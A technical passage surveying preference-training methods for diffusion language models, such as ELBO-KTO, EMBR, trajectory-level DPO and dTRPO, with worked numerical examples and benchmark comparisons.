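bad response: λ · [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

The weight λ can differ between good and bad responses, which helps when one kind is much more common. In the original method, z is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy for the prompt.

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) adapts this to diffusion models. The resulting method, ELBO-KTO, replaces r with the ELBO margin, which is the response's ELBO under the policy minus its ELBO under the reference, and uses VRPO's techniques to reduce the noise. Each example requires ELBOs for one response instead of two, so it takes about half the memory of a DPO pair.

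The reference point z is harder to replace, because estimating the KL divergence would require generating new responses and scoring them. Jindal and colleagues instead use the average ELBO margin of the responses in the current training batch, which requires no extra computation. Training treats this average as a constant, so it still raises the ELBO of good responses and lowers that of bad ones, and the average affects only how strongly each response counts.

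The choice of z matters because the KTO loss is steep when r is near z and nearly flat when r is far from z on either side. Suppose β is 0.2 and all the margins have drifted to around −30, with a good response at −28 and a bad one at −32. With z = 0, the good response is on the flat part of the curve and has almost no effect on training. Setting z to −30 makes its effect about 65 times larger.

Jindal and colleagues tested the batch average on about 13,500 labelled examples. They measured how often GPT-4o mini chose the trained model's answer over the original LLaDA's, counting each tie as half.

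| β | Learning rate | Win rate without baseline | Win rate with batch average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 55.5% | 64.8% | 9.3 |
| 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.6% | 65.9% | 5.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.4% | 64.7% | 7.3 |

They say subtracting the batch average helps because it keeps the scores on the steep part of the curve and reduces noise. They also prove that no other baseline shared by the whole batch leaves less noise in the scores. But with a batch of eight and separate masks for each response, subtracting the average removes only one-eighth of the variance, so the first reason probably accounts for most of the improvement. The comparison is with using no baseline, so it doesn't show how the batch average compares with KTO's original reference point.

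A later workshop talk on the same work, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2026), includes tests of the sampling techniques. Raising the number of samples from two to four to eight increased the win rate from 57.0% to 62.5% to 65.9%. Spreading the eight samples over eight time steps instead of one made no difference (65.9% versus 66.0%). Without shared masks, the win rate fell to 61.1%.

Shared masks therefore mattered more here than in most of Zhu and colleagues' tests, possibly because of the shape of the loss. In DPO, a large error in the score gives the pair a weight near 0 or 1, whereas in KTO, a large error in either direction moves the response to a flat part of the loss curve, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

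### What a difference of bounds guarantees

All the techniques so far reduce the error in estimating the ELBO, but none reduces the gap between the ELBO and the log-probability. Shankar (2026), in *Energy Matching based Preference Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, objects that preference losses depend on differences between log-probabilities, and that a difference between two lower bounds is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true difference. It is therefore unclear why improving the difference between the bounds should improve the model.

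The objection is correct as a matter of arithmetic. Let the gap be the amount by which the log-probability exceeds the ELBO. Then

ELBO_θ − ELBO_ref = log-ratio + gap_ref − gap_θ

The error is positive if the reference has the larger gap and negative if the policy does. In the "New Zealand" example, the gaps are 0.006 for the reference and 0.001 for the policy, so the ELBOs give a log-ratio of 0.529, above the true value of 0.524.

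Substituting the ELBO for the log-probability is a more serious problem for rejected responses, because training can lower the ELBO without lowering the log-probability. The gap between the two can grow instead. For a preferred response, raising the ELBO raises the minimum possible value of the log-probability.

Suppose "New Zealand" is the rejected answer, and an update widens the gap between the probabilities the policy gives it in the two unmasking orders. The probability of "Zealand" after "New" rises from 0.8 to 0.98, and the probability of "New" when "Zealand" is visible falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The ELBO falls from −0.969 to −0.993, which lowers the loss. But the probability of the answer rises from 0.380 to 0.385 with random unmasking, and from 0.40 to 0.49 with a decoder that writes "New" first.

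### Adding an upper bound

Shankar's remedy is part of a method called Energy Matching Based Realignment (EMBR). It starts from the formula for the ideal policy in the DPO derivation, under which the log-ratio of every response equals r(x, y)/β − log Z(x). EMBR trains on responses with numerical rewards and penalises the squared distance from this target. It has three versions:

- The basic loss is [log-ratio(y) − r(x, y)/β + c(x)]², where c(x) is a small additional network's estimate of log Z(x).
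- The contrastive loss compares two responses to the same prompt, so log Z(x) cancels as it does in DPO. It penalises the squared difference between the gap in their log-ratios and the gap in their rewards divided by β.
- The upper-bound loss replaces each log-probability in the contrastive loss with a range, from a lower bound to an upper bound. It then finds the smallest and largest values the difference could take and penalises whichever has the larger square.

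If the bounds hold, the third loss is never smaller than the true contrastive loss, so lowering it far enough must also lower the true loss.

This requires an evidence upper bound. For any γ of at least 1,

log π(y | x) ≤ (1/γ) · log [average of p(o)^γ]

With γ = 1, this is the exact log-probability, and larger values of γ give looser bounds. For the policy in the original "New Zealand" example, γ = 2 gives a bound of −0.966, just above the true value of −0.968. Combining the bounds for both models places the log-ratio between 0.517 and 0.532.

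For a long response, this formula has the same problem as the exact probability, because it averages products over whole orders. SPG, a reinforcement learning method, therefore uses a version that treats each token separately. For each token, it averages μ(token | state)^γ over random states in which that token is masked and takes the logarithm. It then sums the results over all tokens and divides by γ. This version needs an added constant to be a valid upper bound, but SPG can ignore the constant when calculating gradients because it doesn't depend on the network's parameters.

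Shankar's formula leaves out the constant, which matters because the upper-bound loss uses the bound's value as well as its gradient. Without the constant, the formula can fall below the log-probability. Suppose seeing "Zealand" raises the probability of "New" from 0.5 to 0.9, while seeing "New" lowers the probability of "Zealand" from 0.8 to 0.4. The true probability of the response is (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.46. With γ = 1, the token-by-token formula gives 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Restoring the constant would guarantee an upper bound, but the constant grows without limit as the unmasking steps become finer, so the range would be too wide to be useful.

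The upper bound is also harder to estimate. It takes the logarithm of an average, so an estimate from a few masks tends to be too low and may not be an upper bound. If the ELBO falls below the true log-probability by the same amount for the policy and the reference, subtracting the two ELBOs cancels the error. Shankar's range has no such cancellation, because its width is the sum of the widths for both models and both responses.

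An upper bound may still be useful in training even if it isn't strictly valid. In SPG, Wang and colleagues always raise the ELBO of good responses and compare several ways of handling bad ones. The table shows accuracy averaged over three response lengths. MATH500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH, and in Countdown the model has to reach a target number with arithmetic.

| Treatment of bad responses | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
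|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| Lower their ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| Lower their upper bound | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Lower a mixture of both | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Lowering the ELBO of bad responses isn't guaranteed to lower their probability, but it produces most of the improvement over ignoring those responses. Switching to the upper bound raises accuracy by up to 3.7 points but slightly reduces it on MATH500. A mixture of the two bounds does best on all four tests. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to lower gradient noise. They prove that the best mixture has a less noisy gradient than either bound alone.

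The evidence for EMBR's own upper-bound loss is weaker. With a fixed dataset, it beat the contrastive version on all three benchmarks. The margin on GSM8K was 5.4 points, but both versions scored below the original LLaDA there.

### How large is the gap?

Zhu and colleagues respond to the objection by arguing that the gap is negligible for a well-trained model. They add that the symmetric DPO loss reduces any remaining error by subtracting one response's error from the other's.

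This answer can be tested because the gap has an exact form. *DiPOD* (Jiang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is a KL divergence between two distributions over trajectories. The first comes from masking the response at random. The second is the model's own distribution over trajectories, given that it ended with this response. For "New Zealand", the first gives each order a 50% chance. The second gives them 52.6% and 47.4%, in proportion to 0.40 and 0.36, so the divergence is 0.0014.

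The gap is therefore zero when every order gives the response the same probability. When the orders differ modestly, the gap is roughly half the variance of log p(o) across orders. Pre-training pushes the gap towards zero for text like the training data, since shrinking it is one way to raise the ELBO. When the gap is exactly zero, the ELBO and the log-probability also have the same gradient, because the gap is at its minimum and a small change to the model barely affects it. So Zhu and colleagues' argument is sound for a well-trained model at the start of preference training.

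The lower bound becomes a less reliable substitute for the probability as training continues. Jiang and colleagues trained a tiny model that writes two tokens, each either A or B, so that they could calculate the exact gap between the ELBO and the log-probability throughout training. The gap grew substantially when they trained the model by reinforcement learning with the ELBO in place of the log-probability (FPO). Using SPG's upper bound slowed the growth but didn't stop it. The gap stayed small when they added a term to each update that raised the ELBO of every response the model had just generated, including the bad ones.

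The same term also helped LLaDA, raising FPO's accuracy from 12.5% to 75.4% on Countdown but only from 81.5% to 83.2% on GSM8K. These gains don't prove that the gap was the cause. Leaving aside a limit on the size of updates, adding the term to FPO is the same as adding 0.05 to the score that determines how much training raises or lowers each response's probability. Training then lowers the probability of bad responses less strongly, which could make it more stable for reasons unrelated to the gap.

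Nobody can calculate the gap exactly for a model of LLaDA's size, because that would require summing over all orders. Turok and colleagues' exact scores suggest that it may not be negligible for long responses. Their small model's average log-probability differed between left-to-right and confidence-based unmasking by only 0.02 per token, but that is about 24 over 1,024 tokens. If the log-probabilities of random orders typically differed from their average by even 5, the gap would be about 12. That is large enough to distort a preference score if the gap changes during training, or if it changes more for one response in a pair than for the other.

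## What cancels when the policy is compared with a reference model?

DPO uses the probability of a response only through the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy, so any factor shared by both models cancels. In a diffusion language model, if the schedule doesn't depend on the network's predictions, it contributes such a factor to every unmasking step. This makes the log-ratio of a trajectory much simpler than either probability alone.

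### DPO over whole trajectories

The derivation of DPO starts from an objective that rewards good responses and penalises the policy for diverging from the reference. To adapt it to diffusion models, researchers apply the penalty to trajectories instead of finished responses:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ(τ | x) ‖ π_ref(τ | x))

The new penalty is never smaller than the old one, because it has an extra part:

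KL over trajectories = KL over responses + average KL over the routes to each response

The extra part penalises a policy that writes the same responses as the reference but reaches them by different routes.

If the reward depends only on the finished response, this stricter penalty doesn't change which responses the ideal policy writes. As explained earlier, the ideal policy multiplies the reference probability of every trajectory that ends in y by the same factor, exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x). The factor therefore moves outside the sum over those trajectories:

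π*(y | x) = [Σ π_ref(τ | x)] · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) also stays the same, because summing over all trajectories is the same as summing over each response's trajectories and then over all responses. The result is the ideal policy of ordinary DPO. The trajectories leading to each response keep the same relative probabilities as under the reference model, so the extra part of the penalty is zero.

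In the "New Zealand" example with random unmasking, the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.125 to the trajectory that unmasks "New" first and 0.100 to the one that unmasks "Zealand" first, for a total of 0.225. If the reward multiplies the probability of this response by 1.6, the ideal policy assigns them 0.20 and 0.16, for a total of 0.36. The trained policy in the example assigns them 0.20 and 0.18, which are 1.6 and 1.8 times the reference probabilities. With a reward that depends only on the finished text, an ideal policy would multiply both probabilities by the same factor, because both trajectories produce the same text.

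Solving for the reward and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives the usual DPO loss, with the log-ratio of one trajectory for each response. The β log Z(x) term cancels as before, because both trajectories start from the same prompt.

But a diffusion model may be unable to reach this ideal policy. Suppose the reference fills in two words at once, choosing "New" or "Costa" for the first and "Zealand" or "Rica" for the second, each with probability 0.5. If the reward favors real countries, the ideal policy writes "New Zealand" and "Costa Rica" often, and "New Rica" and "Costa Zealand" rarely. A policy can do this if it writes one word at a time, but not if it chooses the two words independently. In practice, the log-ratio of a trajectory is therefore only approximately equal to the log-ratio of its response.

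### From image generators to masked text

Wallace and colleagues (2024) developed trajectory-level DPO for image generators, whose trajectories lead from random noise to a finished picture. Their method, Diffusion-DPO, faced the same problem of having two finished outputs and no record of how a model would have produced them. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) and *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) both describe how it gets to a loss that developers can compute:

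1. The derivation calls for the average log-ratio over the routes by which the policy could have produced the picture. Sampling those routes is intractable, so Diffusion-DPO adds noise to the finished picture and uses the resulting trajectory instead.
2. The log-ratio of a trajectory is a sum over its steps, so one step chosen at random, multiplied by the number of steps, gives an unbiased estimate.
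3. The average over steps is inside the function −log σ. This function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality, moving the average outside gives an upper bound on the loss. Training can then use one noisy version of each picture at a time.

The first of these changes makes no difference for the ideal policy, because all its routes to a given output have the same log-ratio, but it is an approximation for any other policy. The third change introduces the same bias that VRPO is designed to reduce by averaging over several masks.

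*Preference-Based Alignment of Discrete Diffusion Models* (Borso, Paglieri et al., 2025) first adapted DPO to discrete diffusion models, which generate data such as text. Its method, D2-DPO, treats time as continuous. In a very short interval dt, a masked position receives the token v with probability (dt/t) × μ(v | state). Because the predictions for all tokens add up to one, the position stays masked with probability 1 − dt/t, whatever the network predicts. The policy and the reference can therefore differ only when a token appears.

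For masked models, this leads to a simple loss. Training draws a time t, masks each token of both responses with probability t, and computes

loss = −log σ( (β/t) · [S(y⁺) − S(y⁻)] )

where S(y) is the sum of log [μ_θ(token | state) / μ_ref(token | state)] over the masked tokens of y. Each response takes one forward pass through each model, or four passes per pair. With a single mask shared by the two models, VRPO's preference score has essentially the same form.

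Borso and colleagues tested the method on strings of bits rather than on language. They trained a small model to represent an integer i as i ones followed by zeros, then gave it preference pairs in which the preferred string represented an odd number and the rejected one an even number. The share of odd numbers among its outputs rose above 90%. The share of valid strings fell at first, then rose above the reference model's. The loss can therefore change what a model generates without destroying the structure it has learned, but results on such short, regular strings are little evidence of how the method would work on responses of several hundred words.

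### The ratio for one unmasking step

The same cancellation works for steps of any size. Zhang and colleagues prove this as the basis for dTRPO (Trajectory Reduction Policy Optimization), a preference-training method presented at ICML 2026. They assume that the model treats each position independently within a step, as random unmasking does, so the probability of the whole step is a product with one factor per position.

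When the clock moves from t to an earlier time s, each position has one of three factors:

| Position | Factor under the policy | Factor under the reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already holds a token | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stays masked | s/t | s/t | 1 |
| Receives a token | (t − s)/t × μ_θ | (t − s)/t × μ_ref | μ_θ / μ_ref |

A visible token stays as it is, so it contributes 1. A position that stays masked contributes a number that depends only on the schedule. A newly unmasked token contributes a schedule factor and the network's prediction, and the schedule factor is the same in both models. Multiplying the last column over all positions gives the ratio-reduction theorem:

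π_θ(τₜ₋₁ | τₜ, x) / π_ref(τₜ₋₁ | τₜ, x) = ∏ᵢ [μ_θ(token i | τₜ) / μ_ref(token i | τₜ)], over the newly unmasked tokens i

The "New Zealand" example shows the schedule dropping out. Take the trajectory in which "New" appears in the first step and "Zealand" in the second, under two different clocks:

| Clock | Policy | Reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 0.5 → 0 | (0.5 × 0.5) × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.100 | (0.5 × 0.5) × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625 | 1.6 |
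| 1 → 0.9 → 0 | (0.1 × 0.5) × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.036 | (0.1 × 0.5) × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.0225 | 1.6 |

The bracket is the probability that "New" appears in the first step, the next number is the probability that the second position stays masked, and the last is the predicted probability of "Zealand". The second clock makes the trajectory much less likely under both models, but the ratio of the two trajectory probabilities is still 1.6. The log-ratio for this order is therefore ln 1.6 = 0.470.

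Borso and colleagues show that the cancellation also holds for models that can correct themselves by masking a visible token again. If the policy and the reference model do this at the same fixed rate, the remasking terms cancel. The loss keeps its form, with a larger weight on the log-ratios.

Neither probability is easy to compute alone, and Zhang and colleagues stress that the theorem holds only for ratios. The schedule factors can account for most of a trajectory's log-probability. If a model writes 512 tokens one at a time in random order, these factors multiply to 1/512!, which adds about −2,686 to the log-probability. The token predictions would add only about −66, at the average of −0.128 per token that Wang and colleagues measured for LLaDA.

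The schedule factors don't depend on the network's parameters, so they have no effect on the gradient of a log-probability. They matter in DPO because the weight of each pair depends on the value of the score. Without a reference, a 512-token preferred response would start with a score about 1,500 lower than a 256-token rejected one because it has more possible orders. With β at 0.1, that would shift the input to σ by about 150, and the pair's weight would be almost the same however good the predictions were. Dividing by the reference model's probability cancels the schedule factors for each response separately, so differences in length no longer cause this shift.

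### Training without the ratio

Zhang and colleagues tested training without the ratio. Starting from Fast-dLLM v2, they compared dTRPO with two objectives that have no reference policy. One directly raised the probability of randomly masked tokens, and the other raised the ELBO. LiveCodeBench consists of programming contest problems, and IFEval measures whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

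| Training | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 82.3 | 11.6 | 62.1 |
| Raise masked-token probability | 66.3 | 2.4 | 25.7 |
| Raise the ELBO | 80.0 | 11.6 | 51.0 |
| dTRPO | 86.0 | 15.2 | 65.1 |

Raising the probability of masked tokens lowered GSM8K accuracy by 16 points and IFEval by 36. Raising the ELBO did less harm, but the model still followed instructions worse than before training.

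Zhang and colleagues attribute the first result to the missing schedule factors, arguing that a product of token predictions isn't the probability of a trajectory. The missing factors alone can't explain it, because they don't affect the gradient of a log-probability. A more likely cause is which predictions the objective emphasises. If training draws the masked share t uniformly between 0 and 1 and adds up the log-probabilities of all the masked tokens, three-quarters of the terms come from states that are more than half masked, where the model's predictions are largely guesses. The ELBO's weight of 1/t corrects this imbalance, which fits its better results.

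The two weaker objectives also differ from dTRPO in more than the ratio. They don't use rejected responses, so they teach the model to imitate a dataset instead of telling better answers from worse ones. Imitation can make a model worse if its earlier training was on better data. VRPO, which uses rejected responses and a reference policy, reached 83.2% on GSM8K and 65.1% on IFEval with the same training pairs. Most of the difference on IFEval therefore seems to come from preference training rather than from how dTRPO estimates the ratio.

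### What a difference of lower bounds measures

VRPO subtracts one ELBO from another, which seems unrelated to the log-ratio of a trajectory. In fact, the difference is an average of such log-ratios. Let q(τ | y) be the probability that random masking, run in reverse, produces the trajectory τ for the response y. The ELBO is

ELBO(y | x) = average over q of [log π(τ | x) − log q(τ | y)]

Random masking works in the same way whichever model developers are scoring, so the term log q(τ | y) cancels when they subtract:

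ELBO_θ(y | x) − ELBO_ref(y | x) = average over q of log [π_θ(τ | x) / π_ref(τ | x)]

The same result follows from writing the ELBO as the average log-probability over random orders, an equivalence that Turok and colleagues and *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models* (2025) both prove. Subtracting the reference model's average from the policy's gives the average log-ratio.

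The ELBO uses every masked token, while the ratio-reduction theorem uses only the newly unmasked ones. The two are consistent because, under random unmasking, the mean log-ratio of the masked tokens equals the expected log-ratio of the next token to be unmasked.

In the "New Zealand" example, the log-ratios for the two orders are 0.470 and 0.588. Their average is 0.529, the same as the ELBO difference, and the exact log-ratio of the response is 0.524. Weighting the orders differently gives slightly different averages:

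| Orders weighted by | "New" first | "Zealand" first | Average log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference's routes to the response | 55.6% | 44.4% | 0.522 |
| The policy's routes to the response | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0.526 |
| Random masking | 50% | 50% | 0.529 |

The average over the reference's own routes is a lower bound on the exact log-ratio, and the average over the policy's own routes is an upper bound. The error in each is a KL divergence between the two models' distributions over routes to the response. Averaging over random maskings guarantees neither bound. The derivations of Diffusion-DPO and D2-DPO use the policy's routes at first, then replace them with the noising process. In this example, that replacement changes the average from 0.526 to 0.529.

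This partly answers Shankar's objection that a difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on anything. The difference is exactly the average log-ratio over trajectories. For the ideal policy, all the trajectories have the same log-ratio, so the difference also equals the log-ratio of the response. The gaps between the ELBO and the log-probability can then be large, but they are equal in the two models and cancel.

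But a policy can have the right average without being ideal. Suppose training left the "New"-first order at 0.25 and raised the "Zealand"-first order from 0.20 to 0.576. The log-ratios would be 0 and 1.058, which still average 0.529, but the log-ratio of the response under random unmasking would be 0.607. A decoder that always writes "New" first would be no more likely to produce the response than before training. The ELBO difference can't distinguish this policy from the ideal one.

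Bie and colleagues nevertheless used the ELBO difference at the largest scale so far, in the preference training of LLaDA2.0, which has up to 100 billion parameters. They set β to 0.1. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) divides the same difference by response length and evaluates both models on the same masks, as VRPO does.

The ELBO's average over unmasking orders doesn't have to weight them equally. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models* shows that masking some positions earlier than others makes some orders more likely, and the ELBO then gives those orders more weight. Developers could use this to favour orders that resemble the decoder's. But the weights can't depend on the words already visible, so they can't reproduce confidence-based unmasking.

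### When the choice of positions does not cancel

The ratio-reduction theorem assumes that the chance of filling in a position doesn't depend on the network. This is true of random unmasking and of any fixed order, such as left to right. With confidence-based unmasking, each model chooses positions from its own predictions, and the log-ratio of a step has a second term:

log-ratio of a step = log [P_θ(positions chosen) / P_ref(positions chosen)] + Σᵢ log [μ_θ(token i) / μ_ref(token i)]

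In the original "New Zealand" example, the position term is zero because the two models make the same opening predictions. In the earlier variation, training also raises the policy's opening probability of "Zealand" from 0.4 to 0.6, so the two models write the words in opposite orders. The theorem compares the two models on a single trajectory, so it does not cover this case, where no trajectory to the response is possible under both.

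| Trajectory used for scoring | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New" first for both | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.470 |
| "Zealand" first for both | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.993 |
| Each model's own order | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.770 |

The last row shows the exact log-ratio of the response. Developers can compute it by replaying each model's own decoder, as Turok and colleagues do. Scoring both models on the same order underestimates the log-ratio by 0.300 or overestimates it by 0.223, depending on which order is used.

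Raajesh and colleagues argue that training should include the position term. This term can't be trained under a strict confidence rule, because a small change in the network usually leaves the chosen positions the same and occasionally switches them abruptly. They therefore have the decoder choose positions partly at random. It draws them one at a time, without replacement, with probabilities proportional to exp(score / temperature), where a position's score is the log-probability of the token predicted there. A temperature near zero closely reproduces the strict rule. At any higher temperature, the probability of each choice changes smoothly with the network's parameters.

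At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of choosing a position is proportional to the square of the token's probability. If the two models predict the tokens "New" and "Zealand", the modified policy starts with "New" 41% of the time and the reference model does so 61% of the time. Including the position term lowers the log-ratio of the "New"-first trajectory from 0.470 to 0.073 and raises that of the "Zealand"-first trajectory from 0.993 to 1.407. In this case the term is about as large as many of the differences that preference training is meant to measure.

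The proof mentioned earlier, that leaving out the term can hide an improvement, uses a model that writes two tokens, each either a or b. The reward is 1 if the first token is a, and the second token doesn't affect it. But the model's confidence about the second token affects the order in which it fills the two positions, and that order can change its prediction for the first token.

As an invented example, suppose the model gives the first token a 90% chance of being *a* when both positions are masked, but 60% once the second token is visible. Let the position score be the highest token probability, as in the paper's proof, and set the temperature to 0.1. If the highest probability for the second token is 95%, the model fills in that token first 62% of the time, and the expected reward is 0.71. If that probability falls to 50%, the model almost always fills in the first token first, and the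 expected reward rises to 0.89.

Training on token probabilities alone misses this improvement because the reward is the same whether the second token is a or b, so the updates favouring each token cancel on average. The position term supplies the missing gradient, because making the model less certain about the second token changes the order in a way that increases the reward. When Raajesh and colleagues trained LLaDA on its own outputs, adding the term raised accuracy by about two to four points.

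The case for including the term is less clear in offline preference training, because a preference pair shows which finished text people prefer but not the order in which a model should write it. Developers could also make the term cancel exactly by letting the frozen reference choose the positions for both models, but they would then have to run the reference alongside the trained model at every step of generation.

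Zhang and colleagues leave the position term out of dTRPO. They acknowledge that selecting the most confident positions violates their theorem's independence assumption, but report that choosing positions at random during training made little difference to benchmark scores. This supports their choice of which positions to score, but it is weaker evidence for omitting the position term, because every schedule they compared omits it. The term may still be small in their setting, since the policy starts identical to the reference and β limits how far the two diverge, but their experiments don't measure it.

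## How few unmasking steps are enough?

The ratio-reduction theorem simplifies each unmasking step, but a long response still takes many steps. If a block-wise model writes 512 tokens in blocks of 32, with ten steps per block, the log-ratio of the trajectory is a sum of 160 terms, and each term depends on a different state. Zhang and colleagues estimate this sum from 16 terms, one per block, and compute all 16 in a single forward pass. They call this state reduction, and their method, dTRPO, combines it with ratio reduction.

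### One random step per block

Let Δ(s, t) be the log-ratio of step t in block s, and let K be the number of steps per block. Then

log-ratio of the trajectory = Σₛ Σₜ Δ(s, t)

For each block, dTRPO draws one step tₛ at random, with every step equally likely, and multiplies its log-ratio by K:

estimate = Σₛ K · Δ(s, tₛ)

As in Diffusion-DPO, sampling a random step in this way gives an unbiased estimate. Its variance is

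variance = Σₛ K² · σₛ²

where σₛ² is the variance of the K log-ratios within block s. The variances of the blocks add up because dTRPO draws each block's step independently.

The original "New Zealand" example with "New" first is one block of two steps, with log-ratios of 0 and 0.470. Their mean is 0.235 and their variance is 0.235² = 0.055, so the formula gives the estimate a variance of 2² × 0.055 = 0.221, or a standard deviation of 0.470. The noise is as large as the total log-ratio, because the estimate is either 0 or 0.940.

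Real training starts with much less noise because the formula uses the spread of the log-ratios rather than the log-probabilities, and every log-ratio is zero while the policy and the reference are identical. Noise appears only as the policy moves away from the reference, and β scales it down before it enters the loss.

Dividing the response into more blocks also helps. Suppose the log-ratios within a block have a standard deviation of 0.1 (an invented figure), β is 0.05, and each response takes 160 steps:

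| Division of the 160 steps | Standard deviation of each log-ratio estimate | Standard deviation of the preference score | Largest possible bias in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 blocks of 10 steps | 4 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| 1 block of 160 steps | 16 | 1.13 | 0.16 |

The variance is 16 times larger with a single block. Zhang and colleagues argue that small blocks keep the variance moderate, but they don't report how large the spread within a block is in practice.

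The last column shows that the loss is biased even though the log-ratio estimate isn't. As with VRPO, the bias is at most one-eighth of the score's variance. The starting loss is 0.69, so a bias of 0.01 is negligible but a bias of 0.16 isn't.

On their project page, Zhang and colleagues describe state reduction as an unbiased estimate of the trajectory probability, but their proof is about its logarithm. In the two-token example, the true ratio of the trajectory probabilities is 1.6, while the two possible estimates correspond to ratios of 1 and 2.56, which average 1.78. This bias doesn't affect DPO, which uses only the logarithm, but it would affect the reinforcement learning losses that use the ratio itself, for which Zhang and colleagues also recommend the method.

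### Sixteen states in one pass

Sampling one step per block leaves 16 states to evaluate, which would normally take 16 forward passes. dTRPO needs only one pass because a block-wise model does not attend to later blocks, and the text of every earlier block is already known.

Suppose a model writes "The train leaves at nine tonight" in two blocks of three words. Training draws one partly masked state for each block and gives the network two copies of the response:

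| | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Masked copy | The □ leaves | at □ □ |
| Clean copy | The train leaves | at nine tonight |

The block attention mask controls which positions can attend to which. A position in the masked copy of block 2 can attend to the rest of that masked block ("at □ □") and to the clean copy of block 1 ("The train leaves"). It can't attend to the clean copy of its own block, which contains the answer. It also can't attend to the masked copy of block 1, because the model would have finished that block before starting block 2.

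The network therefore receives the same input as it would during generation, so its predictions for each sampled state are exact. By contrast, the single-pass calculation for LLaDA in *d2* gave wrong values because LLaDA doesn't follow the restrictions that calculation requires when it generates text.

A preference pair therefore takes four passes, as in DPO for autoregressive models. But each pass contains the response twice, so it processes up to twice as many tokens. Zhang and colleagues write that their training takes the same resources as ordinary DPO, which is accurate for the number of passes but somewhat understates the computation.

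### The algorithm and its settings

For each preference pair, dTRPO works as follows:

1. Draw a step number from 1 to 10 for each block.
2. Build the packed input for each response, masking each block to match its step number.
3. Run the policy and the reference policy on both inputs.
4. In each block, select the three masked positions with the highest confidence and treat them as the newly unmasked tokens.
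5. Add up log [μ_θ(token | state) / μ_ref(token | state)] over the selected tokens in all blocks. Call the total S(y).
6. Compute the preference score, β · K · [S(y⁺) − S(y⁻)], and apply −log σ.

With β = 0.05 and K = 10, the factor in front of the bracket is 0.5. If S is 0.6 for the preferred response and −0.2 for the rejected one, the score is 0.4 and the loss is 0.51.

Scoring three tokens in each 32-token block, or about 10%, gives 48 scored tokens for a 512-token response. Ten steps of three tokens cover only 30 of a block's 32 positions, so the estimated log-ratio is about 6% too small on average. This is similar to using a slightly smaller β and should make little difference.

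Zhang and colleagues applied the method to the 7-billion-parameter Fast-dLLM v2. Their 500,000 preference pairs came mostly from SmolTalk2, a general collection, with additional pairs for mathematics and code. They trained on the data once, which took five hours on 64 A100 chips.

Each update used 1,024 pairs, so the run had only about 490 updates. The large batch probably helps explain why one step per block is enough. If the sampling errors of different pairs are independent, the standard deviation of their average over 1,024 pairs is 32 times smaller than that of a single pair's error.

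The training also froze the attention layers, which pass information between positions, and updated only the output layer and the MLP layers, which process each position separately. This worked better than updating every weight. Zhang and colleagues suggest it preserves what the model inherited from Qwen2.5.

### Which choices matter

Zhang and colleagues varied one choice at a time to see which parts of the method matter. They tested the trained models on MATH, IFEval and HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests per problem.

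| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steps sampled per block | One or more | Little difference |
| Steps per block | Ten, or fewer steps with more tokens in each | Fewer steps gave worse results |
| Newly unmasked tokens | Most confident, random, or confident with a preference for early positions | Small differences |
| Loss function | DPO, IPO, RSO or APO | Small differences, with DPO best at instruction following |
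| β | A wide range of values | Little difference |

The first two rows show the effects of two different changes. Sampling more steps per block makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average. Using fewer, larger steps changes the average because the model predicts more tokens from the same state, as if they were independent. Only the change in step size made a clear difference, so bias seems to matter more than noise in this setting.

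At the extreme, the model predicts all 32 tokens of a block in one step. Zhang and colleagues tested this one-step (mean-field) estimate with the same data and training settings. It nearly matched dTRPO on GSM8K and was slightly better on IFEval, but the HumanEval+ score fell from 59.1% before training to 51.8%, while dTRPO raised it to 63.4%. Code may suffer more because its tokens depend closely on one another. For example, a variable has to keep the same name throughout a function, and a one-step estimate can't measure whether the policy has learned to match names within a block.

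In the third row, the schedule that favors early positions multiplies each confidence by a bell-shaped (Gaussian) weight that is larger near the start of the sequence. It did best on instruction following, possibly because Fast-dLLM v2 began as an autoregressive model and may still generate text largely from left to right, which this schedule would match more closely.

The alternative losses are different functions of the same log-ratios. IPO, for example, penalises the squared distance between the score and a fixed target. The small differences in the fourth row suggest that the estimator's success doesn't depend on the shape of DPO's loss.

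LLaDA should be a harder case because its whole response is one block. A single pass gives only one state per response, so the variance isn't spread over many blocks. Zhang and colleagues still report a substantial improvement over the original LLaDA, which scored 42.5% on MATH, 34.1% on HumanEval+ and 53.2% on IFEval in their tests.

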